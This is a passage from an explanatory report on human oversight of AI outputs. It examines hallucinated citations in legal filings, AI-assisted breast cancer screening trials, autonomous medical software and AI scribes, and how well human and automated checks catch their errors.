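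A team can collect that many fairly quickly, but one radiologist who reads 50 scans a day, with one seeded error among them, needs 100 working days to see 100 errors. Rereading accepted cases would take even longer, because with a 1 per cent error rate and a 60 per cent catch rate, only about 4 in every 1,000 accepted outputs are wrong. Some rereading is still necessary because it finds the errors that the model actually makes, and those are the best ones to seed.

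Seeded errors are useful only if they look real. Riz à Porta and colleagues had 51 screeners rate 600 images with planted threats, and the screeners judged about a third of the images unrealistic. Some items seemed to pass through another object or lie at an odd angle, while others, such as a gun on top of a small purse, were where no attacker would have put them. The screeners judged 65 per cent of images of loose items in a tray unrealistic, but only 8 per cent of images of bags. If checkers learn to recognise planted cases, the measured catch rate will be too high, and the checkers may start looking for signs of planting instead of signs of error.

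The catch rate also has to be read alongside false alarms, because a screener who stopped every bag would find every planted gun. *Detection measures for visual inspection of X-ray images of passenger baggage* sets out four possible outcomes for each bag, since the screener may call it harmless or suspicious and may be right or wrong in either case. In the experiments on rare targets, people found fewer targets but also raised fewer false alarms, so seeding may also make checkers reject more correct outputs. Finally, the software must withdraw each seeded error as soon as the checker has responded, or a patient could be treated for a made-up result.

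### Whether two checkers are better than one

A second checker helps less when some errors are harder to see than others. If each checker has a 60 per cent chance of catching any error, two who work independently should miss only 16 of the model's 100 errors. If each instead catches 90 per cent of the easy half and 30 per cent of the hard half, the two will miss about 25. And if either can overturn an output alone, they may wrongly overturn almost 100 correct ones, which would leave the hospital with more wrong results than if nobody had checked. The hospital would do better to send their disagreements to a third person, who can go back to the evidence.

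Hospitals have long relied on a second nurse to check certain medicines. Johanna Westbrook and colleagues watched nurses give medicines in a children's hospital and found that these checks were hardly ever independent, because the first nurse usually shared information that could influence the second. Where hospital policy required a double check, the researchers found no clear link between double-checking and fewer errors.

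Nuclear plants try to prevent this by keeping the two people apart. One worker sets a valve, and another later goes to it alone and checks its position without relying on the first worker's report. Airlines have a related rule that mechanics may not inspect their own critical maintenance work. These practices keep the second person independent, but they don't guarantee that he or she will notice a fault.

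The EDPS describes two ways to double-check an automated decision. One person can review another's decision, or both can assess the case separately. Review suits work where there is time to discuss the reasons, while separate assessment keeps one person's opinion from influencing the other's. A wrong AI output can still mislead two people who work separately, so at least one should assess the case without seeing the AI's answer or the colleague's.

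### When not to rely on a human check

A human check offers no protection if the person has too little time to act. When the Uber car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, its safety driver was watching a television programme on her phone. An attentive driver might have braked, but a bored person who has to take over within a second or two will sometimes be unprepared. Vigilance training can't solve this problem. The designers have to provide more time, for instance by holding an action until someone approves it, or use an automatic guard.

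The check is also worthless if the person has nothing to compare the output with. A hospital can give a doctor the patient's notes along with the AI's summary, but nobody can give a judge an equivalent for checking a forecast of reoffending.

Finally, some checkers have no real power to stop a wrong decision. In 2020, the English exam regulator, Ofqual, used an algorithm that gave about 40 per cent of students lower grades than their teachers had predicted. Ofqual's external advisory group could not change how the algorithm was applied. Some managers in the Polish job centres discouraged advisers from overruling the software or forbade them to do so. In Australia's Robodebt scheme, which used income data to claim money back from welfare recipients, staff could overrule the system. But management targets rewarded them for the number of debt notices they issued, and many staff sent notices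 out without a proper review.

Even people with formal authority may put their employer's interests first. The EDPS reports experiments by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre with 1,400 professionals in recruitment and lending. These professionals were no more inclined to follow an AI system's fair recommendations than its unfair ones, and they tended to put the company's interests before fairness. An employer who wants errors caught therefore has to accept the delays and lost business that catching them may cause.

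A powerless checker can make matters worse. Managers may test the system less thoroughly because they expect the checker to catch its errors, and they can blame the checker after an accident.

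## What does adequate checking look like in legal work?

Legal work should suit human checking well, because lawyers usually have time to look up the judgments a brief cites and delete any false citations. Yet by late November 2026, the legal researcher Damien Charlotin had identified 2,334 court cases involving hallucinated material, according to *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026).

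### Who files false citations

Free Law Project is a US non-profit that publishes court records and free tools for searching them. Its guide, *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026), reports that most of the decisions in Charlotin's database involve people who represent themselves, while more than 800 involve licensed lawyers. The barrister Matthew Lee keeps a separate list for the United Kingdom. When it reached 100 entries in October 2026, *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* (Lee, 2026) provisionally attributed 64 per cent to people without a lawyer and 18 per cent to lawyers. The rest were mixed or unclear.

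People without a lawyer can rarely search the commercial legal databases, and many don't know that AI can invent a case. They may also get worse answers. *Legal Reasoning Is Not Lawyering* (2026) describes it as plausible that models hallucinate more when users describe a dispute in everyday language, and that they often build on a user's mistaken idea of the law.

Charlotin normally includes a decision only if the court found or implied that someone had relied on hallucinated content. The database misses false citations that nobody noticed, that a lawyer withdrew in time, or that a court dealt with in an unpublished ruling. It also can't provide an error rate, because nobody knows how many filings people prepare with AI. Nearly 70 per cent of lawyers surveyed said they used AI for legal research, according to Bloomberg Law's *Paying Hidden ‘AI Tax’ May Help Lawyers Stop the Slop* (2025).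 This suggests many errors go unreported. Charlotin thinks there are not that many cases, "all things considered".

The number of cases seems to be falling. Charlotin recorded 462 in the first quarter of 2026, 435 in the second and 376 in the third, and he largely credits better AI tools. Some of the fall may disappear as he adds older decisions that come to light.

### Mata v. Avianca

In the first widely known case, Roberto Mata sued the airline Avianca, alleging that a serving cart had injured his knee during a flight. Avianca replied that he had sued too late. One of Mata's lawyers, Steven Schwartz, asked ChatGPT for precedents and cited several in a brief without confirming them in a legal database. The cases did not exist. A colleague, Peter LoDuca, signed the brief without reading them or checking the research, although his signature should have meant that a second lawyer vouched for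 the brief.

Avianca's lawyers looked for the cases and told the court they could not find them. Mata's lawyers could still have withdrawn the brief, but when Judge P. Kevin Castel ordered them to produce copies, they filed opinions that ChatGPT had written. Schwartz had also asked ChatGPT whether one of the cases, *Varghese v. China Southern Airlines*, was real, and it said yes. This check was not independent, because the same model had produced the case. In June 2023 Castel fined the lawyers $5,000.

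The false case then got into the databases lawyers use to check citations. Castel attached the *Varghese* opinion to his ruling as an example, with a watermark warning readers not to cite it. Westlaw and Lexis, the two main commercial services, copied its full text, according to UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026). They removed the text within days and now put warnings on rulings that discuss invented cases.

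### The Crown Prosecution Service

The Crown Prosecution Service (CPS), which conducts most criminal prosecutions in England and Wales, also represents foreign authorities seeking extradition. In June 2025 it cited two non-existent cases in a document opposing two people who were fighting extradition to Romania. The appeal judgment, *Andreea-Maria Tobosaru v Court of Law Craiolva, Romania* (Sweeting, 2026), describes how the error spread. The CPS lawyer responsible for reviewing the document did not check it properly, and nine days later a barrister repeated the citations in a second document. Nobody had noticed the error by the time the court granted permission to appeal in September. Shortly before the hearing in February 2026, the barrister and the other side's lawyers separately searched for the cases and could not find them.

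The CPS thought AI was the likely source, but saw the failure to check as the critical fault. Managers reviewed 78 other cases by the same lawyer and found no similar problem. They reminded extradition lawyers of their duties and concluded that the risk of recurrence was low. But 78 clean cases only rule out an error rate above about 4 per cent for that lawyer. They aren't evidence about anyone else's work, and a reminder doesn't ensure somebody looks up every citation before a document goes out.

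In April 2026, seven weeks after the CPS had sent the court its explanation, another CPS prosecutor decided to continue prosecuting a boy for an offence he allegedly committed at age 11. Her written record of the decision referred three times to a 2024 case, *R v J*, which does not exist. According to Bot Mutiny's *CPS Prosecutor Relied on Nonexistent Case in Decision to Prosecute Child* (2026), the Chief Crown Prosecutor confirmed the decision six days later, evidently without anyone looking up the case. The CPS disclosed the record more than five months later, less than two weeks before the hearing, and the boy's lawyers then discovered the error.

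The prosecutor explained that she had meant *R v JTB*, a real decision from 2009. The boy's lawyers replied that the legal propositions in her record were not in that case either, an objection nobody could settle without reading the judgment. The High Court called her explanation "unsatisfactory" but let the prosecution continue because it rejected the criticisms of the legal principles themselves (Rose, 2026, *CPS puts another fictitious case before High Court*). The judges did not mention AI or explain where the citation came from, so the decision may not qualify for Charlotin's database. Looking up the citation in April would have exposed the error, whatever its source.

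In all these cases, the opponent's lawyers helped find the errors. An organisation can't rely on this for internal documents, which an opponent may not see for months, if ever.

### Errors in judges' own rulings

Judges also rely on assistants who use AI, and no opponent reads a ruling before it takes effect. In 2025 two US federal judges, Julien Neals in New Jersey and Henry Wingate in Mississippi, withdrew rulings that contained hallucinations. Neals's opinion misreported the outcomes of earlier cases and quoted passages that did not appear in them. Wingate's order, which blocked a state law on diversity teaching, misquoted the law and named people who were not parties to the case, according to The Washington Times (2025).

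The Volokh Conspiracy's *Two Federal Judges Apologize For Issuing Opinions With AI Hallucinations* (2025) gives the judges' explanations. A law student in Neals's office had used ChatGPT for research even though the judge prohibited it, and nobody caught the student's errors before the opinion was issued. Wingate had a review procedure that included citation-checking software, but his staff published an early draft that had not gone through that procedure. A procedure like this needs to block publication until someone has recorded that the checks are complete.

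Interim guidance for the federal courts recommends that judges and staff independently verify everything AI produces. The Volokh Conspiracy advises anyone who loses a case to check the ruling for hallucinations, since checking costs less than an appeal.

### Five questions about a citation

Looking up a case settles only whether it exists. Hicks matches several kinds of mistake with what can catch them, and adding a check on quotations gives five questions:

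| Question | Database | Another AI model | Lawyer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the case exist? | Can usually settle it | Useful if it searches a database | Follows up cases the search can't find |
| Is the quotation exact? | Can settle it if it has the full text | Can locate the passage | Reads the words around it |
| Does the case support the point? | Cannot tell | Can flag doubtful citations | Has to read the case |
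| Is it still good law? | Can flag later decisions against it | Can help to interpret them | Decides whether they affect the point |
| Is the argument sound? | Cannot tell | Can suggest objections | Has to decide |

Free Law Project's Citation Lookup finds the case for one citation at a time, and developers can use a related service to check a whole brief against more than 18 million citations. The case name has to match as well as the citation number. *Who Checks the Citations?* (Liu, Stammbach and Henderson, 2026) gives an example in which a citation for "In re Grand Jury Subpoenas" leads to a real case about a company called National Gypsum. A failed search doesn't prove that a case is fake, because the database may not include it.

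Even an exact quotation may come from a dissenting judge, or from the court's summary of an argument it went on to reject. The lawyer needs to read enough of the judgment to know whose view it is.

A correct citation to a real case can still mislead. In a Pennsylvania defamation dispute that Liu and colleagues describe, a lawyer cited *Blackwell v. Eskin* for the rule that a plaintiff must identify the exact defamatory words and where they came from. The case exists and the citation leads to it, but it contains no such rule. A lawyer who checked only that the case existed and concerned defamation would have approved the citation, much as physicians accepted wrong diagnoses when a cited passage seemed to support them. When Demir (2026) examined Charlotin's database in *Commit or Abstain?*, 933 of its 2,203 entries involved a real authority cited for something it did not support.

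Lawyers check whether a case is still good law with a citator, a database that records how later courts have treated each decision. The established ones require a subscription. Free Law Project is building a free citator and testing it on examples that more than 80 volunteer legal experts helped prepare. A lawyer still needs to interpret a citator's warning, because a later court may have overturned a judgment on one issue and left the rest intact.

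Finally, a brief can have perfect citations and still harm the client. Hicks describes tests by Harvey, a company that sells legal AI, in which even the strongest models sometimes conceded points unnecessarily or dropped strong arguments from earlier filings. Only someone who knows the case and what the client wants can judge whether a concession was wise. A panel of models is a doubtful substitute for that person, since on questions of Colombian law the majority answer was less accurate than the best single model's answer.

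### How well AI checks citations

Liu and colleagues tested whether AI could take over more of this work. They took excerpts from briefs that lawyers had filed before ChatGPT existed, planted errors in half of them, and added some case summaries written by language models. GPT-5 with search tools caught 84 per cent of the false citations, 95 per cent of the altered quotations and 83 per cent of the misrepresented cases. It caught only 53 per cent of the wrong page numbers, partly because page numbers are hard to find in free sources.

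It also raised many false alarms. Its F1 score, which combines the catch rate with the share of flags that are correct, was 55 per cent. Given the catch rate, this implies that only about 4 in 10 flags were correct. About a quarter of the citations in the test contained an error. That share would be lower in a careful lawyer's brief, so even fewer of the flags would be correct. The false alarms may be acceptable if a lawyer can dismiss each one quickly, but the tool would still miss about one misrepresented case in six.

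Demir tested whether models recognise when none of the answers offered is right. Each question showed a passage from a judgment that cited another case, and asked which of five holdings (the legal conclusions of a court) the passage was citing. In 1,670 of the 5,314 questions, Demir replaced the correct holding with a similar one from elsewhere, so the right answer was "none". Six ordinary language models chose a holding in 38 to 86 per cent of those questions. Jev, the model that gives probabilities instead of writing text, did so in 30 per cent, but it wrongly answered "none" in 26 per cent of the questions that included the correct holding.

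Accepting the best language model's answer only when a second model agreed halved its wrong citations but sent more questions to a person. These results probably understate what AI can do with a full brief, because Demir used mostly cheap models on low reasoning settings and gave them only the passage, not the judgment it cited. A lawyer should therefore give an AI checker the text of the judgment, and shouldn't ask it to choose the best authority from a list without checking that at least one fits.

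### How often legal tools invent law

The best-known error rates, which are now out of date, come from a study by Magesh and co-authors published in 2025. It found that commercial legal research tools hallucinated on 17 to 33 per cent of queries. These tools look up legal documents before they answer, and some companies had advertised theirs as free of hallucinations. Looking up real documents makes a tool less likely to invent a case, but the tool can still misread what it finds.

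In a newer study, Liu and colleagues gave eight generations of ChatGPT the same 92 requests for legal documents and checked more than 8,000 citations. They counted a citation as false only if the case did not exist or its name did not match the reference. The rate of false citations fell from around 25 per cent for GPT-3.5 to 1.2 per cent for a 2024 version of GPT-4o, but was 6.6 per cent for GPT-5.1, released in late 2025. Liu's figures are shares of citations, while Magesh's is a share of queries and includes subtler errors, so comparing them doesn't show whether specialist tools are better or worse than ChatGPT.

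Even a low rate of false citations can put errors in many documents. If each citation has a 6.6 per cent chance of being false and errors are independent, a brief with 20 citations has a 74 per cent chance of containing at least one false citation. At a rate of 1.2 per cent, the chance is about 21 per cent. Errors probably cluster in some briefs, which would lower both figures. Newer models also cite more cases per document, and more obscure ones, so their citations take longer to check.

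GPT-5.1 is now a year old, and current models may do better, as Charlotin believes. But the fall in his count is mostly a fall in errors that courts notice. It is easy to prove that a case was invented, but a judge may mistake an AI's misdescription of a real case for ordinary bad advocacy.

### Does checking use up the time saved?

Yuvaraj (2025) argues in *The Verification-Value Paradox* that the more efficiently AI produces legal work, the more lawyers need to check its output manually, so its net value to them is often negligible. The argument is based on lawyers' duties to be honest and not to mislead the court, which they can't hand over to a tool.

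A practitioner's reply in Slaw, *GenAI, the Verification-Value Paradox*, argues that lawyers already verify everything, including memos from junior colleagues, and that editing a decent draft is faster than writing one from scratch. It also points out that Yuvaraj has no measurements of how long checking takes, and suggests that many litigators never read the cases they cite anyway. A British lawyer replied in the comments that he had not seen litigators do this in more than thirty years of practice. He added that invented cases create a new kind of work, because someone can search for a long time before concluding that a case does not exist.

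Whether AI saves time once checking is included depends on what the lawyer would have done without it. Suppose a brief cites 30 cases and reading the relevant part of each takes 15 minutes, for a total of seven and a half hours. A lawyer who would have read them during research would spend those hours anyway, so the AI still saves drafting time. For a lawyer who would have copied the citations from an old brief, the reading is extra work, though the old brief needed checking too. Automatic lookup reduces the time wasted on invented cases, but it can't shorten the reading. The saving is likely to be larger for documents that cite little law, such as a letter to a client or a chronology of events.

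If a firm expects AI to save those seven and a half hours, its lawyers will be tempted to skip the reading. Axios' *AI is still getting things wrong, more confidently than ever* (2026) cites research in which service workers' main reason for not validating AI output was that nobody was paying attention to the errors. A firm could counter this by checking the citations in a sample of finished briefs against the judgments. It could also plant false citations in drafts to measure how many are caught.

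### Court rules and sanctions

Courts increasingly make the person who files a document confirm that someone has checked it. In May 2026 the Florida Supreme Court changed the state's court rules to require filers to verify that "the legal authorities identified exist and are accurately cited". A lookup can establish that an authority exists. "Accurately cited" could mean only that the name and number are right, or also that the case supports the argument, which someone has to read the case to check. A proposed rule in Texas is more explicit, Demir reports, because signers would state that their citations, quotations and holdings are not fabricated. The State Bar of California has proposed requiring lawyers to verify that cited authorities exist and are accurate.

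A signature doesn't guarantee that anyone checked the filing, as *Mata* showed. The signer also needs time to check it. In a Delaware case described in Law360's *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared*, a local lawyer received a brief with invented authorities at the last minute. He took responsibility for its errors, and the judge fined only the other two lawyers. A firm could leave time for checking by setting its own deadline a day or two before the court's. Some judges have begun to order changes in procedure as well as impose penalties. In Maine, a judge ordered a lawyer to take a course on AI and create "clear procedures" at her firm to prevent further errors, according to Bloomberg Law's *Lawyer Who Misused AI Issued Non-Monetary Sanctions by Judge* (2026).

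Financial penalties have risen. In April 2025, a New York judge put the usual range at $1,500 to $5,000. By December, an Oregon court had fined a lawyer $15,500, and an Illinois firm and one of its partners had to pay $59,500 to the opposing firm that found their false citations, according to Bloomberg Law's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025). Paying opposing lawyers for their time gives them a reason to check citations.

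There is little evidence that any of this reduces errors. About 90 per cent of the 712 decisions in Charlotin's database at the end of 2025 dated from that year, long after the publicity about *Mata*. Some judges have concluded that earlier, lighter sanctions did not deter lawyers. The Alabama Supreme Court sanctioned a lawyer who repeated the mistake after promising not to, as reported in Scientific American's *AI keeps inventing fake cases. Lawyers keep citing them*. But the use of AI was growing too, and there might have been more false citations without the sanctions. The decline in 2026 is just as hard to interpret, because models improved while penalties rose and new rules came in. Comparing Florida's courts with those of similar states, before and after May 2026, would provide better evidence.

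Sanctions are also a poor answer to the errors of people without lawyers, who often don't know that they need to check. A court could run every new filing through an automatic lookup and ask the filer to correct any citation the software can't find. Liu and colleagues recommend automated checking along with better public access to legal data, which the lookup would need. The lookup would catch most invented cases before a judge or an opponent spent time on them, but someone would still have to read the real ones.

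## When may AI replace one of the human checks in medicine?

Many European breast screening programmes have two radiologists read every mammogram. A programme can replace one of them with software and still have a person look at every image, so breast screening is a good place to study what happens when a human check is removed. Programmes also have a practical reason to try this, since radiologists are scarce and nearly all the mammograms they read show no cancer.

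### Two readers and a way to settle disagreements

In the German mammography screening programme, two radiologists independently read each woman's images (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025, *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*). If either finds something suspicious, both discuss the case with a head radiologist, and the clinic recalls the woman for more tests only if the suspicion remains. British clinics send disagreements to arbitration, where a third expert or a panel reviews the images and decides. The discussion or arbitration keeps the second reader from just adding a second set of false alarms.

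Even when two people read each mammogram, they miss some cancers. Interval cancers are those found between screenings, usually because the woman notices a symptom. Radiologists could have spotted an estimated 20 to 30 per cent of them on the previous mammogram, according to ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* (2026).

A second reader has little to find if almost none of the scans show cancer. In the German data, software tagged 154,891 of the scans in the AI group as normal, and radiologists found cancer in 20 of them, or about 1 in 7,700. Among the rest, they found it in about 1 in 64. If software can sort scans this well, a programme might drop the second reading for those tagged as normal without missing many more cancers. But these figures leave out any cancers the radiologists missed.

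### The Swedish trial

The MASAI trial tested this kind of sorting (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025, *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer*). Between April 2021 and December 2022, researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women at four Swedish sites either to the usual reading by two radiologists or to screening with AI. In the AI group, the software gave each examination a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read those that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10. The researchers told radiologists to recall women whose risk scores were in roughly the top 1 per cent unless the finding was obviously a false alarm. When the software failed to analyse an examination, the fallback was the usual reading by two radiologists.

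About 92 per cent of the women in the AI group had only one reader. Lång, Josefsson and colleagues (2023) checked for harm after about 80,000 women had taken part, and did not halt the trial because detection had not fallen. The final results on interval cancers come from Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity*, after two years of follow-up:

| | With AI | Two readers |
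|---|---|---|
| Women analysed | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Women recalled | 1,110 | 1,027 |
| Recalled women without cancer | 772 | 765 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |

Radiologists did 44 per cent fewer readings and found 29 per cent more cancers, with almost the same number of false alarms. The interval cancers matter most for safety because they include tumours missed by both the single reader and the software. The researchers had decided in advance to accept the new procedure if it raised the interval cancer rate by no more than 20 per cent. The results are compatible with anything from a 35 per cent fall to an 18 per cent rise, so the procedure narrowly passed. An 18 per cent rise would mean about one extra interval cancer for every 3,200 women screened.

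ecancer reports that AI reduced interval cancers by 12 per cent. That is the difference between the two groups, but it could easily be due to chance. The trial is good evidence that one reader with this software is not much worse than two readers without it, and weaker evidence that it prevents interval cancers.

The extra cancers found at screening are also hard to interpret. Screening with AI found 76 more, but only 11 fewer appeared over the next two years. Some of the other 65 would probably have been found at a later screening, and women with those cancers gained from earlier treatment. Others might never have caused harm, so treating them may have been unnecessary. Of the 76, 53 were invasive, and the number of low-grade cancers confined to the milk ducts did not rise, so harmless cancers are unlikely to account for most of the increase. Later screening rounds should show how many of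 the extra cancers were simply found earlier.

Radiologists had a large part in these results. They recalled only 39 per cent of the women whose scans the software put in the highest-risk group, and recalling all of them would have caused many more false alarms. The researchers showed radiologists the risk score from the start to make them more alert on high-risk scans and slower to recall women with low-risk ones. The software's marks on the image stayed hidden until the end of the reading, so radiologists first searched the image without them.

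The trial used one AI product and one make of mammography machine. Most of its 16 radiologists read more than 5,000 examinations a year, so a clinic with less experienced staff can't assume its single readers would do as well. Radiologists also detected fewer invasive lobular cancers in the AI group, 31 against 40. That difference may be due to chance, but these tumours can be hard to see on a mammogram, so it is worth monitoring their detection separately.

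### An alert after the radiologist has decided

The German study, PRAIM, kept both readers and used AI as a further check. After a radiologist judged a scan normal, the software showed an alert if it rated the scan highly suspicious. The alert marked the suspicious area, and the radiologist could accept or reject it. Among 260,739 women, radiologists saw 2,233 of these alerts and accepted 1,077, which led to 204 cancer diagnoses.

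Eisemann and colleagues believe the programme would otherwise have missed all 204 cancers, but a second radiologist also read each scan and might have found some of them. Radiologists rejected 1,156 alerts, and only follow-up can show how many of those women had cancer.

After statistical adjustment, detection was 17.6 per cent higher with AI, at 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women against 5.7, and the recall rate was about the same. This is weaker evidence than a randomised trial, because radiologists chose whether to use the AI viewer for each scan and could see the "normal" tag in their list of cases before choosing. Some read the scans tagged normal in the AI viewer and switched to their old software for the rest, partly because that software had better tools for studying suspicious images. The AI group therefore had a higher proportion of easy scans.

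The researchers corrected for this by giving more weight to scans that were about equally likely to end up in either group, based on who read them and whether the software had tagged them normal. The correction is reasonable, but the result depends heavily on it, since the unadjusted rates were 6.4 and 6.0 per 1,000, a difference of only about 8 per cent. If radiologists also chose the viewer according to something they saw in the image, the adjustment would not remove that bias. MASAI assigned women to groups at random, so it needed no such correction. PRAIM has the advantage of covering 119 radiologists and five makes of machine, but it had no results on interval cancers when it was published in January 2025.

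The "normal" tag may also have affected how carefully radiologists looked. They spent a median of 16 seconds on tagged scans and 30 seconds on scans with neither a tag nor an alert. They found 0.13 cancers per 1,000 tagged scans in the AI group and 0.23 in the other group. This is a reason to reread some of the tagged scans, but it doesn't prove that the tag made radiologists miss cancers, because the numbers are small and radiologists may have switched viewers when they noticed something suspicious.

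### When nobody reads the low-risk scans

Eisemann and colleagues calculated that if nobody had read the scans tagged normal, the reading workload would have fallen by 57 per cent and the detection rate would still have been 16.7 per cent higher than without AI. But the 20 cancers that radiologists found in those scans would have been missed.

A Spanish trial has tried this. According to the abstract on cancer.fr (2026), radiologists' workload fell by 63.6 per cent and cancer detection rose from 6.3 to 7.3 per 1,000 women. But recalls rose by 14.8 per cent, which was more than the limit the researchers had set. These figures don't include any cancers missed in scans that no radiologist read, which would be found only between screenings (as interval cancers) or at the next one.

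England is now testing less drastic changes on a much larger scale. CNA's *England launches world's largest AI-aided breast cancer screening trial* (2026) reported the launch of the EDITH trial in November. According to ISRCTN's *Artificial intelligence to help healthcare professionals detect cancer* (2025), the trial will randomly assign clinic days to the usual two readers, one reader followed by AI, or a MASAI-style procedure in which AI determines whether one or two people read each scan. At least one person will read every image, and scans with a very high AI score will always go to arbitration. The researchers will count interval cancers over at least three years.

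Even a good trial covers only the software it tested. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model* compares two versions of the MASAI software on Norwegian mammograms. The older version gave the top score to 87.1 per cent of the cancers found at screening, and the newer one to 93.5 per cent. This improvement also changes which women get a second reader. Both versions gave the top score to only about 45 per cent of interval cancers, so under the MASAI rule most of those scans would have had a single reader.

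Moving the software to another clinic can have a similar effect. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* reports that Google's mammography system did well on 115,973 stored examinations from the National Health Service. When researchers connected it to 12 working sites, however, the new data differed enough that they had to reset its threshold. The software did not yet influence patients' care, so the mismatch harmed nobody. A clinic can do the same by running new software without acting on its results before using it to decide who gets a second reader.

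### Decisions without a clinician

Some medical software gives a result that no clinician reviews. The best-established example is IDx-DR, now called LumineticsCore, which checks for diabetic retinopathy, damage to the back of the eye that can cause blindness. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorised it in 2018. Staff at an ordinary doctor's surgery photograph the patient's eyes, and the software reports whether it has found more than mild disease. If it has, the patient goes to an eye specialist; otherwise, the patient returns for another test in 12 months. If the photographs are too poor to judge, staff take new ones or refer the patient.

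The FDA limited the system to adults with diabetes who had not previously been diagnosed with retinopathy, and warned against using it on people with symptoms such as persistent vision loss. Michael Abràmoff and colleagues tested it on 900 patients at ten primary-care sites and checked its results against specialists' readings of more detailed images. It detected 87 per cent of the patients with more than mild retinopathy and correctly cleared 91 per cent of the others.

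Missing about one case in eight is easier to defend in screening for diabetic eye disease than in an emergency department, where it would be unacceptable. The disease usually develops slowly, the test is repeated every year, and many people with diabetes otherwise have no eye examination at all. However, repeating the test protects patients less than it seems to, because an eye that is hard to read one year may be hard to read the next.

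Software can also report normal chest X-rays. ChestLink, from the Lithuanian company Oxipit, received European certification in 2022. It writes the final report when it finds no abnormality and sends every other image to a radiologist. Louis Plesner and colleagues tested it in 2023 on X-rays from 1,529 patients at four Danish hospitals. It flagged 99.1 per cent of the abnormal images but cleared only 120 of the 429 normal ones, or 8 per cent of all the X-rays. A threshold cautious enough to be safe therefore saved radiologists little work in these hospitals, though it would save more in a clinic where most patients are healthy.

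The Danish researchers used experts' readings of the same X-rays as the correct answers. If a tumour was invisible to the experts, the study counted the image as normal, whereas in MASAI the tumour could later appear as an interval cancer. A hospital that lets software report X-rays alone should therefore reread a random sample of the images the software clears and check cancer registries for all the patients it clears.

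Prescription renewal is a newer case. In January 2026, Utah announced a pilot in which an AI system from the company Doctronic renews prescriptions for about 190 common drugs, excluding controlled drugs such as opioid painkillers. The system asks the patient about symptoms and medical history, and passes the request to a doctor if the answers raise a concern. Doctors were to review the first 250 renewals in each class of drug before the system could renew drugs in that class on its own.

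The list of drugs limits the harm, but it is harder to limit what can go wrong with an interview than with a photograph. A patient may forget to mention a new medicine or not recognise a side effect, and nothing then prompts the system to call a doctor. Pharmacists still check for some interactions. The initial review is also small. If physicians found no serious error in 250 renewals, they could rule out only serious error rates above about 1.2 per cent, and much rarer errors would matter for a drug that thousands of people take. To measure the harm, the state would need to follow patients and compare their hospital admissions with those of people whose doctors renewed the same drugs.

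The case for removing a human check is strongest in breast screening. The software has a narrow task, cancers it misses usually become known within a few years, and two people still read the scans it rates as highest risk. MASAI also counted missed cancers in both groups, so researchers could compare the new procedure with the old one rather than judge the software's reliability in general. The eye test also has a narrow task and can refer patients to a specialist, but its main trial did not follow patients to see who lost sight. Prescription renewal can refer patients to a doctor, but no study has yet compared patient outcomes.

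### Generative tools in the consulting room

Language models take on a much wider task than sorting mammograms. The best evidence on them from ordinary clinics comes from a tool that adds a check. Penda Health, a chain of primary-care clinics in Nairobi, worked with OpenAI on AI Consult, which reads the clinician's notes during a visit and warns of possible mistakes. It shows green when it finds no problem, yellow for an advisory warning, and red for a warning the clinician must look at. The clinician still makes every decision.

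In 2025, Robert Korom and colleagues reported a trial covering 39,849 visits at 15 clinics. They randomly assigned clinicians, not patients, to work with or without the tool (cluster randomisation), so that no clinician could learn from the tool and then treat patients in the comparison group. Independent physicians who reviewed a sample of the records found 16 per cent fewer diagnostic errors and 13 per cent fewer treatment errors among clinicians with the tool. Patients' reports of whether they had recovered did not differ significantly between the groups.

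The reviewers judged the written record, so a tool that prompts clinicians to write fuller notes could raise the scores more than it improves care. Even if the whole gain is real, clinicians and software produced it together, so it doesn't show that a clinic could use the tool and employ fewer qualified staff.

Evidence for AI second opinions is less directly related to patient outcomes. In *AI Consilium*, Bokov, Panin and colleagues (2026) compared reports that eight language models wrote on published cases. Another language model, calibrated against physicians' ratings, graded the reports for accuracy, reasoning and safety. This kind of test can help a hospital choose a model, but it doesn't measure how often patients would be harmed if such reports replaced a specialist's opinion.

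### Notes that nobody can check

Many doctors now use AI scribes, which record a consultation, transcribe it and use a language model to write the medical note. The doctor no longer writes the note, and the only check left is the doctor reading the draft before signing it.

An AI scribe can invent an examination that never took place, leave out a symptom, turn "no chest pain" into "chest pain", or attribute a relative's illness to the patient. Elham Asgari and colleagues measured some of these errors in 2025 by having clinicians compare AI-written notes with transcripts. They found invented content in 1.47 per cent of 12,999 sentences and classed 44 per cent of those errors as major, meaning they could affect diagnosis or treatment. The notes also omitted 3.45 per cent of transcript sentences. Newer models may do better, but even a low error rate per sentence can leave errors in many notes.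 At 1.47 per cent, a 30-sentence note has about a 36 per cent chance of containing invented content, if the errors are independent.

These figures don't include errors in the transcript itself. Allison Koenecke and colleagues found in 2024 that Whisper, OpenAI's speech-recognition model, added invented phrases or sentences when transcribing about 1 per cent of their audio segments. If the transcript names the wrong drug, the note will probably repeat the error. Comparing the note with the transcript won't then reveal it, so a checker would need to listen to the recording.

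Some scribe products delete the recording once they have made the transcript, usually to protect patients' privacy. The doctor can then check the note only against memory, which is unreliable after a day with 25 patients. An invented detail is especially hard to catch because it usually fits the rest of the visit, and an omission leaves no text to check. Without the recording, the clinic also can't measure the notes' error rate later, or find out after an injury whether the patient had mentioned the symptom.

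Keeping every recording forever would create a serious privacy risk. A clinic could instead store each one securely for a few weeks, link each sentence in the note to the matching moment of audio, and have someone check a random sample of signed notes against the recordings before deleting the audio. Patients can help by reading their notes, since they were in the room, but they may not notice that a symptom is missing if they don't understand its importance.

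## What backup do power grids, plants and driverless cars need?

When lightning strikes a high-voltage line, equipment has about a tenth of a second to isolate the fault, while the rest of the grid has to keep running. That leaves no time for a person to step in, whereas a doctor who doubts an AI-written note can usually ask the patient again. Engineers developed backup methods for such conditions long before they had machine-learning models, so those methods are a useful standard for judging newer systems.

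### Backup before AI

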